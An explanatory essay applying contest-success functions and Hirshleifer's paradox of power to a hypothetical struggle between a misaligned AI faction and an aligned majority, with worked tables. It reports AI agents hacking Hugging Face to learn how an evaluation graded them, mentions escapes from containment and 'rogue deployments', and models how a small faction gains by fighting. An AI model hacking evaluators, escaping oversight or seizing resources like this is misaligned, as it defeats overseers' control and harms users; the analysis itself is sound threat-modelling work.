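# Contest Success Functions and the Paradox of Power in AI Conflict

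## The question and the parts of a contest model

In economics, a contest is a game in which each side spends resources it cannot get back to win a prize, or a larger share of one. Economists have used contests to model wars, lawsuits, election campaigns and lobbying. The same models can describe a conflict between a misaligned faction, made up of AI systems that have come to pursue goals their developers and users do not share, and an aligned majority, made up of humans and the AI systems that act for them. In the model, the faction holds a small share r of the world's resources, chiefly computing power and the AI systems that run on it, and the majority holds the rest, 1 − r. If the two sides fight over what the world produces, does the faction end up with a share larger or smaller than r?

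Contest theory gives some reason to doubt that a side with 95% of the resources would easily defeat a side with 5%. In *The Paradox of Power*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1991) argued that poorer combatants often gain on richer ones because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting, though not when fighting is decisive enough. Whether that argument applies to AI depends on details that this simple statement leaves out.

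No misaligned faction of this kind is known to exist. The nearest case dates from the spring and summer of 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them (Kapoor and Narayanan, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, 2026). Axios wrote that the agents had "built an organization" (*The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, 2026). That is coordinated misbehaviour, but a faction in a contest model also needs resources that it controls and can keep. According to *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026), AI agents have already broken into other systems and broken out of containment, but full escape is still hypothetical.

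An earlier assessment supports this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied whether the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026 could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents keeps working on its own and no human knows about it or has approved it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents could plausibly start small ones but could not make them highly robust, and that robustness would probably rise substantially within months. So contest models are tools for reasoning about a possible faction, not for estimating how likely one is to arise.

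### The parts

*The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the field, defines a contest by its contenders, the actions open to them, a prize, the cost of each action, and a function that links everyone's actions to each contender's success. A contest between two sides combines these parts as follows.

Each side starts with some resources and divides them between production and fighting. The resources it commits to fighting are its *effort*, written F (or x, where the sides contest a prize of fixed value). A side uses up its effort whether or not it wins, unlike a buyer in an ordinary purchase, who keeps the money if he doesn't get the goods.

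The *contest success function* is a formula that takes both sides' efforts and returns each side's success, written p. A side's p rises with its own effort and falls with its opponent's, and the two values of p add up to one. The choice of formula matters a great deal, and the main candidates need their own discussion.

The *prize* is whatever the sides are fighting over. In the simplest case, a side's payoff is its p multiplied by the value of the prize, minus the effort it spent.

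Each side's best choice of effort depends on what it expects the other to do. A side's *best response* is the effort that gives it the highest payoff for a given effort by the opponent. An *equilibrium* is a pair of efforts that are best responses to each other, so neither side can do better by changing only its own effort. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Corchón credits the concept to John Nash, who in 1950 generalised an idea that Cournot had put forward in 1838.

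### An example to check by hand

Let two sides contest a prize worth 100 units, and let each side's success equal its share of the total effort. A side that spends 15 against an opponent's 25 has made 15 of the 40 units of effort, so its p is 37.5%. Suppose that side 2 spends 25. Side 1's options then look like this:

| Side 1's effort | Side 1's p | p × 100 | Side 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
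| 15 | 37.5% | 37.5 | 22.5 |
| 25 | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 35 | 58.3% | 58.3 | 23.3 |
| 75 | 75% | 75 | 0 |

Side 1's best response to 25 is 25. Since the sides are identical, the same holds for side 2, and the equilibrium is 25 each. This matches the general solution for two identical contenders that Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) derive in *Economics of Conflict*. The other figures in the example are calculations from their payoff formula, not published results.

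Other starting points show why the efforts settle there. If side 2 spent only 4, side 1's best response would be 16, for a payoff of 64. Side 2 would then do best to raise its effort to 24, and side 1 would respond with just under 25. Against a very large effort, side 1 would do better to hold back. If side 2 spent 64, side 1's best response would again be 16, but its payoff would be only 4.

The two sides together use up half the value of the prize. If both had spent nothing and split it evenly, each would have had 50 instead of 25. But mutual restraint is not an equilibrium under this rule, because a side facing an unarmed opponent could spend a single unit, win the whole prize and end up with 99. Garfinkel and Skaperdas attribute the waste to the absence of any authority above the two sides that could enforce an agreement to disarm. A side can therefore keep its position relative to its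 opponent and still be much poorer than it would have been at peace. The question about the faction concerns relative position, p compared with r, and does not address how much both sides lose.

### Two readings of p

In the example, a p of 50% could mean half of the prize or an even chance of winning all of it. Hirshleifer (1989) allows both readings in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, but some contests fit one better than the other. In Corchón's lobbying example, two opponents try to move a policy in opposite directions on a scale from 0 to 1, and p is the point where it ends up. In a lawsuit over land, one party typically gets all of it, so p is the chance of winning.

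For AI, the first reading describes a standoff in which the faction keeps some data centres and part of the economy, and the majority keeps the rest. On the second reading, either the faction takes control of everything or the majority shuts it down.

For risk-neutral players the difference has no effect on behaviour. A risk-neutral player cares only about its average payoff, so it is indifferent between 50 units for certain and a 50% chance of 100. It therefore chooses the same effort in both cases, and the equilibrium is the same. Garfinkel and Skaperdas make this point for their own models, and add that the actual outcomes can still differ greatly. Most of the standard results assume risk neutrality, so they hold under either interpretation. That assumption is convenient for a contest over mining rights but doubtful for one over humanity's future, because a 5% chance of losing everything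 is hardly equivalent to a certain loss of 5%.

### Fixed prize and common pool

In the example, the prize was worth 100 however much the sides spent on fighting. Economists call this a *fixed prize*. Hirshleifer criticized the earlier literature for mostly considering only fixed prizes. He pointed out that resources used for fighting could have produced something, and that a fuller model would normally let the value of the prize depend on what the contenders do.

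In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's version of the *common pool* model, which they set out under the old label of guns and butter, each side turns every unit of its resources into either a unit of fighting or some amount of output. All the output from both sides goes into one pool, and the contest determines who gets it, so a side can lose even what it produced itself. If p is a share, it is both the fraction of its own output that a side defends and the fraction of its opponent's output that it seizes.

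Give each side 50 units of resources, let a unit of resources make a unit of output, and keep the rule that success equals the share of total effort. If both sides put 25 into fighting, they produce 50 units between them and each expects 25, just as before. In fact every payoff in the table comes out the same, apart from the last row, which a side with 50 units cannot afford. Under this particular rule, a side's share of the combined fighting bill equals exactly its own effort. It makes no difference, then, whether each side pays its own bill or both bills come out of the pool. (This too is a calculation from the two payoff formulas rather than a published result.)

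The two families give different results under other rules. Suppose decisiveness, which measures how strongly an advantage in effort turns into success, is half what it was in the example. The solutions in Garfinkel and Skaperdas then give an effort of 12.5 per side for the fixed prize of 100, and about 16.7 for the common pool. Each side fights harder over the pool because when it takes a unit out of production, it loses only the part of that unit it would have kept, here half. The pool also shrinks as both sides fight, which weakens the incentive to fight, but it shrinks only a little when effort is low.

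For the question about a small faction, the more important difference is where r enters the model. In the common pool, resources limit what a side can put into fighting, so a faction with 5 units out of 100 can never put in 25. The basic fixed-prize contest has no budgets, so the sides differ only if the modeller gives them different stakes, different costs or a ceiling on effort. The common pool is therefore better suited to studying the effect of having few resources, and the fixed prize to studying the effect of wanting to win more than the opponent does.

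### From guns to computing power

In the AI case, effort is the computing power and AI labour (the work that AI systems do) that a side puts into attack or defence. The faction might run agents that search for software flaws, take over servers or deceive the people who run those servers. The majority's effort would include patching the flaws, monitoring its own systems and hunting for rogue copies. The simplest models count attack and defence together as one quantity. Production is everything else, including research, manufacturing, services and building more data centres. The prize is control over future output.

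Treating computing power as effort is an assumption, but in one respect computing power fits the models better than guns do. The guns-and-butter model lets resources move freely between fighting and production. A farm is hard to turn into an arsenal, but the same chips can run a bookkeeping agent in the morning and an agent that probes a network in the afternoon.

Whether to model the prize as a common pool or as fixed depends on what one thinks the fight is about. If it is about this decade's economy, heavy fighting would noticeably shrink the prize, and the common pool seems right. If the winner decides what happens over a very long future, the resources used in fighting may be trivial next to the prize, which would then be close to fixed.

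Thompson (2025) notes in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that economists have written little about existential risk from AI, and the existing models often divide the sides differently. Thompson's own model sets a misaligned superintelligence against humans. In the basic version, the superintelligence first chooses whether to trade with humans or steal from them, and the humans then choose whether to punish theft. In Mohseni (2026), *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, humans and AI bargain over a single unit of resources, and the terms depend on what each would get if the talks failed. Mohseni's model takes the costs of a breakdown as given.

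A contest model differs from both in that the sides choose how much to devote to fighting, and their strength follows from those choices. One could use it alongside a bargaining model, to work out what each party would get if bargaining failed. Garfinkel and Skaperdas stress that arming can matter without open conflict, since arms also deter and improve a side's position in negotiations. The sides are also divided differently, because the aligned majority includes AI systems, quite possibly most of them and as capable as the faction's. The contest is between unequal quantities of similar resources, rather than between humans and something far more intelligent.

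All of this takes r as given. A faction might get its share through theft, through escape, or because a widely used AI model turned out to have the wrong goals, and contest models do not explain which. They also treat each side as a single actor with a single purpose. Garfinkel and Skaperdas openly adopt this simplification in their basic models, but it is much harder to accept for a coalition as broad as the aligned majority.

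### Where the models come from

As far as Garfinkel and Skaperdas know, Trygve Haavelmo was the first economist to model the choice between producing and taking, in 1954. He thought appropriation mattered for understanding economic development. His econometrics was enormously influential, but Garfinkel and Skaperdas judge that this part of his work had no discernible effect on the profession.

The contest itself came from a separate strand of work, Gordon Tullock's papers of 1967 and 1980 on rent-seeking, in which people spend resources to capture a privilege such as a monopoly instead of producing anything. The 1980 paper supplied the contest success function that most later work has used. From the late 1980s Hirshleifer joined the two strands by putting a contest success function into a model where the contenders also produce. Michelle Garfinkel, Herschel Grossman and Stergios Skaperdas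 published similar models between 1990 and 1992, and a sizeable literature followed. In 2006 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of a contest success function for conflict, so the choice of formula has rested largely on theoretical argument. In Tullock's formula, success depends on the ratio of the two efforts. Hirshleifer opened the argument in 1989 by pointing out that success could instead depend on the difference between them.

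## Ratio-form and difference-form contest success functions

For two sides with efforts F1 and F2, Tullock's *ratio form* is

p1 = F1^m / (F1^m + F2^m)

and Hirshleifer's *difference form* is

p1 = 1 / (1 + exp(k(F2 − F1)))

where exp(z) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. Both m and k are positive numbers that measure decisiveness.

The effects of m and k are easiest to see in the odds, p1/p2. In the ratio form, the odds are (F1/F2)^m, so a side with twice its opponent's effort has odds of 2 to 1 at m = 1, 4 to 1 at m = 2 and 16 to 1 at m = 4. In the difference form, each extra unit of effort multiplies the odds by exp(k). At k = 0.04, the value Hirshleifer used in his examples, a lead of about 17 units gives odds of 2 to 1, whether the leader has 20 units or 2,000.

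The table gives side 1's success for three pairs of efforts, calculated from the two formulas.

| Form | 40 against 60 | 5 against 95 | 0 against 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, m = 1 | 40% | 5% | 0% |
| Ratio, m = 2 | 30.8% | 0.28% | 0% |
| Ratio, m = 4 | 16.5% | 0.0008% | 0% |
| Difference, k = 0.02 | 40.1% | 14.2% | 11.9% |
| Difference, k = 0.04 | 31.0% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Difference, k = 0.08 | 16.8% | 0.07% | 0.03% |

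When the two sides' efforts are similar, the difference form with a suitable k gives almost the same results as the ratio form, but the results diverge when efforts are lopsided. With k = 0.04 and m = 2, the two forms agree closely at 40 against 60, but at 5 against 95 the difference form gives the weaker side almost ten times the success that the ratio form does. A small misaligned faction would be in the lopsided range, so researchers could not use data from evenly matched contests to determine which formula applies to it.

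Both formulas extend to any number of sides in the same way. Each side's effort becomes a score, and its success is its share of all the scores. In the ratio form the score is F^m, which gives

pi = Fi^m / (F1^m + F2^m + … + Fn^m)

and in the difference form it is exp(kF), which gives

pi = exp(kFi) / (exp(kF1) + exp(kF2) + … + exp(kFn)).

If a third side with 100 units joins the contest between 40 and 60, the three get 20%, 30% and 50% under the ratio form with m = 1, and about 7%, 16% and 77% under the difference form with k = 0.04.

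### Zero effort and a little more

In the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything as soon as its opponent commits anything, however little. Hirshleifer considered this a flaw. A nation may sensibly surrender even to an enemy it cannot appease, he argued, if it expects to keep something, and it often will, because locating and extracting all the spoils costs the victor resources even when nobody resists. In the difference form an idle side keeps 1/(1 + exp(kF2)). At k = 0.04 that is 1.8% against 100 units and 31% against 20. (This is also why the difference form allows equilibria in which one side or both spend nothing, which the ratio form rules out.)

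*The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise* (2025) repeats the objection and supports it with military history, including Clausewitz's view that defence is the stronger form of fighting and a list of defence-dominated periods from medieval Europe to the First World War. But medieval castles and trenches are a form of effort, so they show that defenders can get more out of each unit of effort, not that they can keep a share without fighting.

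 A garrison behind walls is not idle, and a modeller can represent its advantage in either form by giving the defender's effort extra weight.

A variant of the ratio form that adds a constant to each side's score also gives an idle side a share, as the difference form does. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya mention this variant, which Amegashie studied in 2006, in *Contest Functions*, a survey of the formulas and their foundations. With m = 1 and a constant of 5, an idle side facing 100 units has 5 points out of 110 and keeps 4.5%.

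Hirshleifer's other objection concerns returns to effort, meaning the success a side gains from one more unit of effort. He argued from military experience that this gain is greatest when a force goes from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. The curve of p1 against F1 should therefore get steeper until the forces are equal and less steep after that, which puts its *inflection point* at equal forces.

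The difference form has this property for every k. In the ratio form, returns fall from the very first unit if m is 1 or less. If m is greater than 1, they rise only until

F1/F2 = ((m − 1)/(m + 1))^(1/m)

at which point p1 = (m − 1)/(2m). At m = 2, returns stop rising when a side has 58% of its opponent's effort and a p of 25%. At m = 4 the figures are 88% and 37.5%.

In the ratio form with m = 2, a side facing an opponent with 60 units adds 20.8 percentage points to its success by going from 20 units to 40, 19.2 by going from 40 to 60, and 14 by going from 60 to 80. In the difference form with k = 0.04, the same steps add 14.2, 19 and 19 points, so the steps just below and just above equality add the same amount, and the step from 20 to 40 adds less.

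The contrast is sharper for a very weak side. Against 95 units, a faction's first unit of effort takes it from 0% to 1.04% in the ratio form with m = 1, but only from 2.19% to 2.28% in the difference form with k = 0.04. The gain is about twelve times as large in the ratio form, which gives a poor side much more reason to start fighting.

The evidence for rising returns up to equality comes from land warfare. Hirshleifer cites T. N. Dupuy's study of combat between Allied and German forces in the Second World War. The curves in that study generally have their inflection point slightly away from equal forces, which Dupuy attributed to the German army's greater effectiveness per unit. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) cites Clausewitz for the same pattern of rising returns up to equality. Whether contests between AI agents follow this pattern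 is an open question.

Hirshleifer thought that different conflicts called for different formulas. He expected the ratio form to fit clashes on an undifferentiated battlefield, with full information and weapons that stay effective. He thought the difference form tends to apply where there are refuges, where information is poor, and where the victor gets tired or distracted. A hunt for rogue copies of an AI model could easily meet his conditions for the difference form, since the copies might sit on machines that nobody watches and the majority would also have an economy to run. A struggle over a handful of known data centres would be closer to his conditions for the ratio form.

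### Where the formulas come from

In *Contest success functions*, Skaperdas (1996) derived both the ratio form and the difference form from axioms, which are general properties that one might expect a contest to have. The key axiom is *independence from irrelevant alternatives*, which for contests means that the outcome between any two sides depends only on their own efforts, not on any third party's. In the three-sided example at m = 1, the odds between the sides with 40 and 60 units are 2 to 3 whether or not the side with 100 takes part.

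Together with some more basic axioms, independence implies that each side's success equals its share of the total score. One further assumption determines how a side's score depends on its effort, F. The score must be F^m if multiplying everyone's effort by the same number leaves every side's success unchanged, or exp(kF) if adding the same amount to everyone's effort does.

Independence is a strong assumption in a war. For example, it would fail if the third side directed most of its attacks at one of the other two, because the victim would have less left to fight its other opponent.

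Another way to derive the formulas is to assume that each side's performance equals its effort plus a random amount of luck, and that the better performance wins. If the luck follows the extreme value distribution, a lopsided bell curve, each side's chance of winning is exactly the difference form. Jia and colleagues credit this result to McFadden, who worked on the statistics of individual choice. Normally distributed luck gives a similar S-shaped curve but no explicit formula, which is probably why contest theorists seldom use it.

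The ratio form results when luck multiplies effort instead of adding to it. According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas, the first such derivation was an exercise in a 1992 book by Hirshleifer and Riley, and it covered only two sides and m = 1. Hao Jia later extended it to any m and any number of sides, assuming that luck follows what he calls the inverse exponential distribution. He also proved that, with more than two sides, no other distribution of independent luck produces the ratio form.

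Jia interprets m as a measure of how little noise there is in the contest. When m is close to zero, the contest is nearly a pure lottery. As m grows without limit, the contest approaches an all-pay auction, in which the side that exerts more effort always wins. Raising k has the same effect in the difference form.

A derivation of the ratio form from research competitions is more directly relevant to computing power. In a model by Baye and Hoppe, which Jia and colleagues describe, firms pay for research trials, each trial produces a design of random value, and the firm with the best design wins. Every trial is equally likely to produce the best design, so a firm's chance of winning is its share of all the trials, which is the ratio form with m = 1.

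The same reasoning would apply if a faction and a majority both set AI agents to search for software flaws and the side with the most valuable find won, provided the attempts were independent. If many copies of one model kept trying the same ideas, doubling the number of copies would less than double the number of useful attempts, and m would be below 1.

### Defenders, draws and certain victory

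Both formulas treat the sides alike, so equal efforts bring equal success. To favour one side, a modeller can weight the scores. In the ratio form this gives

p1 = φF1^m / (φF1^m + (1 − φ)F2^m)

where φ, a number between 0 and 1, is side 1's success when the efforts are equal. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that Clark and Riis derived this version from axioms and that Grossman and Kim used it to distinguish attack from defence. They add that the defender typically has the advantage, but not always.

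Either side in an AI conflict could be called the defender. The majority defends most of the world's computers, but a faction already established on hidden servers would be defending those servers. Suppose m = 1, the faction commits 5 units against the majority's 95, and the defender's weight is 0.75. The faction then gets 1.7% if the majority is the defender and 13.6% if the faction is. With equal weights, it would get 5%.

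In the difference form, by contrast, the same weight amounts to a head start of a fixed number of units. At k = 0.04, a weight of 0.75 is worth about 27 units of effort, which is decisive in a contest between forces of 10 or 20 but barely noticeable if one side leads by 500.

Some contests also end without a winner. One way to allow for this is to add a constant s to the sum of the scores:

p1 = F1^m / (s + F1^m + F2^m)

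Adding a positive constant s to the denominator of the ratio form makes the two sides' chances add up to less than one, and the remainder is the chance of a draw. Garfinkel and Skaperdas suggest thinking of the constant as the score of a third player, Nature, whose victory is a draw. With an exponent of m = 1 and s = 10, efforts of 40 and 60 give chances of 36.4% and 54.5%, with a 9.1% chance of a draw. If both efforts grow tenfold while s stays the same, the chance of a draw falls to about 1%.

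Jia also derived a version in which draws do not fade with size, by multiplying the opponent's score by a constant c greater than 1:

p1 = F1^m / (F1^m + cF2^m)

At m = 1 and c = 2, efforts of 40 and 60 give the two sides 25% and 42.9% chances of winning, which leaves a 32.1% chance of a draw. Multiplying both efforts by the same factor doesn't change these probabilities. For a misaligned faction, a draw could mean surviving without gaining any ground. Whether draws become rarer as both sides grow depends on which of these formulas is right.

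In all the versions so far, a side that makes some effort has at least a tiny chance. Che and Gale studied a formula of another kind in 2000, in which p1 rises in a straight line with the gap in effort until it reaches 0 or 1:

p1 = 1/2 + c(F1 − F2), cut off at 0 and 1

With c = 0.01, the side with 40 units against 60 has a 30% chance of winning, almost the same as in the difference form with k = 0.04. But a side that is at least 50 units behind is certain to lose, so a faction with 5 units against 95 has no chance.

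Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016), in *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions*, generalised this formula by replacing effort with its impact, which can be any increasing function of effort. They also start from a different axiom about pairs. Under the consistency axiom that others had used, a contender with no chance against the whole field also has no chance against any single rival. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages point out that a sports team may be unable to win a tournament but still able to win a match, and their axiom allows for that. They place Hirshleifer's difference form in the same family as the ratio form because it satisfies the older consistency axiom, so the common labels are misleading.

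Their own family includes a version that depends only on the ratio of efforts, in which impact rises with the logarithm of effort. In its simplest two-sided case,

p1 = 1/2 + (1/2) ln(F1/F2), cut off at 0 and 1

where ln is the natural logarithm. Efforts of 40 and 60 give 29.7%, close to the ratio form with m = 2. A side with less than about 37% of its opponent's effort is certain to lose, and an idle side keeps nothing. If p is the faction's chance of taking control of everything, the choice between this formula and the ratio form decides whether a small faction poses a small risk or none.

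### When both sides grow

Multiply both efforts by ten, so that 40 against 60 becomes 400 against 600. In the ratio form nothing changes, and the weaker side still has 40% at m = 1 or 30.8% at m = 2. In the difference form with k = 0.04, its success falls from 31% to about 0.03%. The gap has grown from 20 units to 200, and the odds against the weaker side have gone from about 2.2 to 1 to nearly 3,000 to 1. (These figures are calculations from the formulas, not published results.)

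In a passage from *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (2000) that Cubel and Sanchez-Pages quote, Hirshleifer acknowledged that the difference form gives 1,000 soldiers against 999 the same outcome as 3 against 2. He wrote that any reasonable allowance for randomness would give the weaker side a better chance in the larger battle.

This is a practical difficulty for AI because the quantities involved are growing so fast. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), a short analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You and Isabel Juniewicz found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reported that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year, and the capacity to run AI agents 4.6-fold. If those rates continued, computing capacity would grow tenfold in about two and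 a half years, and agent capacity in about a year and a half.

Suppose that a faction and a majority both grew at the same rate, so that the faction's share r of the world's resources stayed constant. Its prospects would also stay constant in the ratio form, but in the difference form with a fixed k they would collapse within a few years. A faction that expected this collapse would have reason to fight early, and the majority would have reason to delay, but these incentives depend on the choice of formula.

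It also depends on keeping k fixed, which is hard to justify over a period of rapid growth. Unlike m, k depends on the unit of effort. A modeller who switches from counting chips to counting thousands of chips has to multiply k by 1,000 to get the same results. In the derivation from luck, a fixed k means the absolute size of luck stays constant as the forces grow, whereas in the ratio form luck grows in proportion to them.

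The best model may lie between the ratio and difference forms. If luck is the sum of many small independent events, its typical size grows with the square root of the forces, so a tenfold increase in effort makes luck about 3.2 times as large. With k adjusted to match, the weaker side's chance of winning in the example would fall from 31% to about 7%. If luck consists of a few big events, such as the discovery of a flaw that opens every server of a certain type, its effects may grow in proportion to the number of servers, and the ratio form is the better approximation.

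Setting k equal to 4 divided by the total effort would also make the difference form independent of scale. The weaker side would then have 31% at 40 against 60 and at 400 against 600, and an idle side would keep 1.8% however large its opponent. But returns to effort would no longer rise all the way to equal forces. Ewerhart proved that they cannot do so in any smooth formula that treats the sides alike and is independent of scale. Returns are already falling when the forces are equal because such a formula responds to percentage changes in effort, and one more unit is a smaller percentage of a larger force.

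A modeller therefore has to choose between Hirshleifer's inflection point and independence from scale. Independence from scale seems more important when a faction and a majority share in the same rapid growth. The argument for the inflection point is based on battles between armies of comparable size, and a faction with 5% of the world's computing power would be far from that point.

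## How the poorer side gains ground: Hirshleifer's paradox of power

Hirshleifer's model of 1991 combines the ratio form with a common pool. Each side divides its resources, R, between productive effort, E, and fighting effort, F:

E1 + F1 = R1 and E2 + F2 = R2

The two productive efforts together yield a joint income, I:

I = A(E1^(1/s) + E2^(1/s))^s

The ratio form then divides that income, so side 1 gets p1 × I and side 2 gets p2 × I. Both sides choose at the same time.

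A is overall productivity, which rises with technical progress. It has no effect on how much the sides fight, because doubling A doubles both what a side can seize and what it gives up by taking resources out of production. The parameter s, which is at least 1, measures complementarity, or how much each side's productive effort raises the value of the other's. At s = 1 there is no complementarity, and joint income is A times the sum of the two productive efforts.

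### Equal incomes from unequal resources

When s = 1, A = 1, and the two sides' resources add up to 1, joint income is I = 1 − F1 − F2. The faction is side 1 and holds resources r.

Suppose the faction moves a little more of its resources from production to fighting. For each unit it moves, its share of the pool rises by m × p1 × p2 / F1 (the slope of the ratio form), and it gains that fraction of the joint income. The pool shrinks by one unit, of which the faction would have kept only p1. At the faction's best effort, gain and loss are equal:

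(m × p1 × p2 / F1) × I = p1, which gives F1 = m × p2 × I

The same reasoning for the majority gives F2 = m × p1 × I. Dividing the first result by the second gives F1/F2 = p2/p1. A side that fought harder than its opponent would therefore need to have the smaller share, which the ratio form rules out. So the efforts must be equal, each side gets half, and

F1 = F2 = m / (2(1 + m))

The solution does not depend on r, the split of resources. At m = 1 each side puts a quarter of the world's resources into fighting. The remaining half goes to production, and each side ends up with a quarter. Garfinkel and Skaperdas derive the same solution for two equally productive sides. They add that Hirshleifer called this equal outcome the strong form of the paradox of power. In the weak form, the gap between the sides narrows but does not close.

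A faction with 30 units and a majority with 70 would each commit 25, which is 83% of the faction's units and 36% of the majority's. Both end with 25 units, the faction down from 30 and the majority down from 70, so the faction gains only relative to the majority.

The poorer side invests relatively more in conflict because it gives up less income when it moves resources out of production. Suppose instead that both sides put half of their resources into fighting, 15 units against 35, with m = 1. The faction would get 30% of a pool of 50. With one more unit of effort, it would gain about 0.7 units of income from a larger share and lose 0.3 from the smaller pool. The majority would gain about 0.3 and lose 0.7. A unit of resources produces the same output in either side's hands, but the majority would have kept 70% of that output and the faction only 30%. The majority therefore reduces its fighting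 effort and the faction increases its own.

Being less productive can also help a side gain ground. In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) show that when property is insecure, the more productive side arms less and receives less, whereas in a secure market it would receive more. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's formula with m = 1, if the majority got four times as much output as the faction from each unit of resources, the faction would put twice the majority's effort into fighting and take two thirds of the pool, provided that neither side committed all its resources to fighting. As an example, Skaperdas and Vaidya point to the knights and lords who consumed more than the peasants they ruled. They also cite Gonzalez, who showed that a side might turn down a better technology, even a free one, to avoid this disadvantage. A rogue faction that cannot openly sell its services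 would be unproductive in this sense, however capable its AI systems were.

### A faction too small to keep up

The two sides end up with equal incomes only if the faction has enough resources for the equilibrium effort, so r must be at least m / (2(1 + m)). This threshold is about 17% at m = 0.5, 25% at m = 1 and 33% at m = 2. Below it, the faction puts all its resources into fighting, and the majority chooses its own effort knowing that the faction's effort is r.

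At m = 1 the majority's income is

(F2 / (r + F2)) × (1 − r − F2)

If T is the total fighting effort, r + F2, this becomes (1 − r/T)(1 − T), or 1 + r − T − r/T. The expression is largest when r/T² = 1, so T = sqrt(r). The majority's effort is therefore sqrt(r) − r, and the faction's share, r/T, is sqrt(r). When r is small, sqrt(r) is much larger than r.

| Faction's resources | Majority's effort | Faction's share | Faction's income | Majority's income |
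|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 21.6 | 31.6% | 21.6 | 46.8 |
| 5 | 17.4 | 22.4% | 17.4 | 60.3 |
| 1 | 9 | 10% | 9 | 81 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 3.2% | 3.1 | 93.8 |

The table assumes 100 units of resources in total, m = 1 and s = 1. The square-root formula and the figures are calculations from Hirshleifer's equations, not published results.

A faction with 10% of the resources takes about 32% of the income, and one with 1% takes 10%. In the second case the majority commits only 9 of its 99 units to fighting, because committing more would make it poorer. With 18 units it would hold the faction to 5.3%, but its own income would fall from 81 to 76.7. With 50 units it would hold the faction to 2%, but its income would fall to 48. Holding the faction to 1% would take all 99 units and leave no income to share.

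The faction, by contrast, gains far more from fighting than from producing. With one unit committed to fighting against the majority's nine, another unit of fighting effort would bring it about 8 units of income, while a unit of production would bring it a tenth of a unit. It would still commit everything to fighting even if it were 80 times as productive as the majority.

Small factions are also the only ones that gain in absolute terms. If peace means that each side keeps what it makes, a faction with 40 units loses 15 by fighting, one with 25 breaks even, and one with a single unit gains eight. In this model, the smallest factions gain the most from fighting relative to their size.

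Hirshleifer recognised that these results depend on fighting not being very decisive. Values of m above 1 considerably change the result for an all-in faction. Experimenters have tested the paradox on human players with the decisiveness condition in mind.

### When each side's production helps the other's

For values of s above 1, the conditions for the best efforts combine into

F1/F2 = (E1/E2)^((s − 1) / (s(m + 1)))

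At s = 1 the exponent is zero and the efforts are equal, as before. When s is above 1, the side that produces less also fights less, though the gap in fighting is always narrower than the gap in production. The smaller side's output is scarce, and each unit of it makes the larger side's output more valuable, so the smaller side gives up more when it takes resources out of production. Garfinkel and Skaperdas warn that the equal split may not hold when production is complementary. Under this formula it doesn't hold when s is above 1, and only the weak form of the paradox remains.

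The loss to the faction is small, however. At s = 2 and m = 1, a faction with 40% of the resources gets 46% of the income instead of 50%. One with 10% gets 28% instead of 32%, and one with 1% gets 9.9% instead of 10%. (These are again calculations from the model.) When s is above 1, no faction puts all its resources into fighting, because its first bit of production is extremely valuable, but the 10% faction still puts in about 85%.

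Hirshleifer illustrates a rising s with two nations that become more closely linked by trade. Groups of AI systems that use similar chips and can do the same jobs would be closer to s = 1. A faction whose systems ran something the majority could not easily replace, such as the control software of a power grid, would raise s.

Trade can also make the majority's position worse. Skaperdas and Vaidya describe a model by Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin in which two countries trade under the threat of future conflict. The smaller country gains relatively more from trade, and it arms more than its size would suggest. If the other country is sufficiently larger, it therefore stops trading altogether, even though it loses its own gains from trade. An aligned majority might refuse to do business with a suspect group of AI systems for the same reason.

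### Redistribution from rich to poor

Hirshleifer applied the paradox to politics, where he thought it explained why governments redistribute income from the rich to the poor. His book *The Dark Side of the Force* quotes the agrarian agitator Mary Lease, who said in the 1890s that Kansas farmers "should raise less corn and raise more hell". Her advice reflects the same trade-off, since a farmer who earns little from corn doesn't lose much by spending the day on politics. The idea applies well beyond armed conflict, as *Theorizing about conflict* (Hirshleifer 1995) counts crime, litigation, strikes and redistributive politics as conflict along with war.

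This is a plausible but incomplete explanation of redistribution. Poor voters usually outnumber rich ones, and votes are a political resource that a measure of wealth leaves out, so the poor may not be the weaker side to begin with.

Skaperdas and Vaidya summarise two papers by Herschel Grossman on how the rich could respond. In these papers, property owners facing a threat of appropriation may prefer to pay for a wage subsidy or accept land reform. Both sides can benefit, because people who earn more from work have less reason to take the owners' property.

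The fight leaves the 1% faction in the table with 9 units and the majority with 81, out of the 100 that they could have produced in peace. A deal that gave the faction 10 and the majority 90 would be better for both, but nothing in the model would enforce it.

### How much of the economy is open to capture

The assumption that most favours the faction is that it can capture anything the majority produces. But much of what an economy makes is hard for rogue software to take, because people eat the food and live in the houses. A bank can also reverse a fraudulent transfer if it notices in time.

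Suppose that a fraction q_s of the majority's output is secure and the rest goes into the pool. An all-in faction produces nothing, so the pool consists entirely of the majority's exposed output. At m = 1 the majority's income is

(1 − (1 − q_s) × r/T) × (1 − T)

where T is again the total fighting effort. By the same steps as before, T = sqrt((1 − q_s) × r), and this is also the faction's share of all income. For a faction with 1% of the resources, the formula gives the following results.

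| Secure share of majority's output | Majority's effort, out of 100 units | Faction's share of all income |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 10% |
| 50% | 6.1 | 7.1% |
| 75% | 4 | 5% |
| 96% | 1 | 2% |
| 99% | 0 | 1% |

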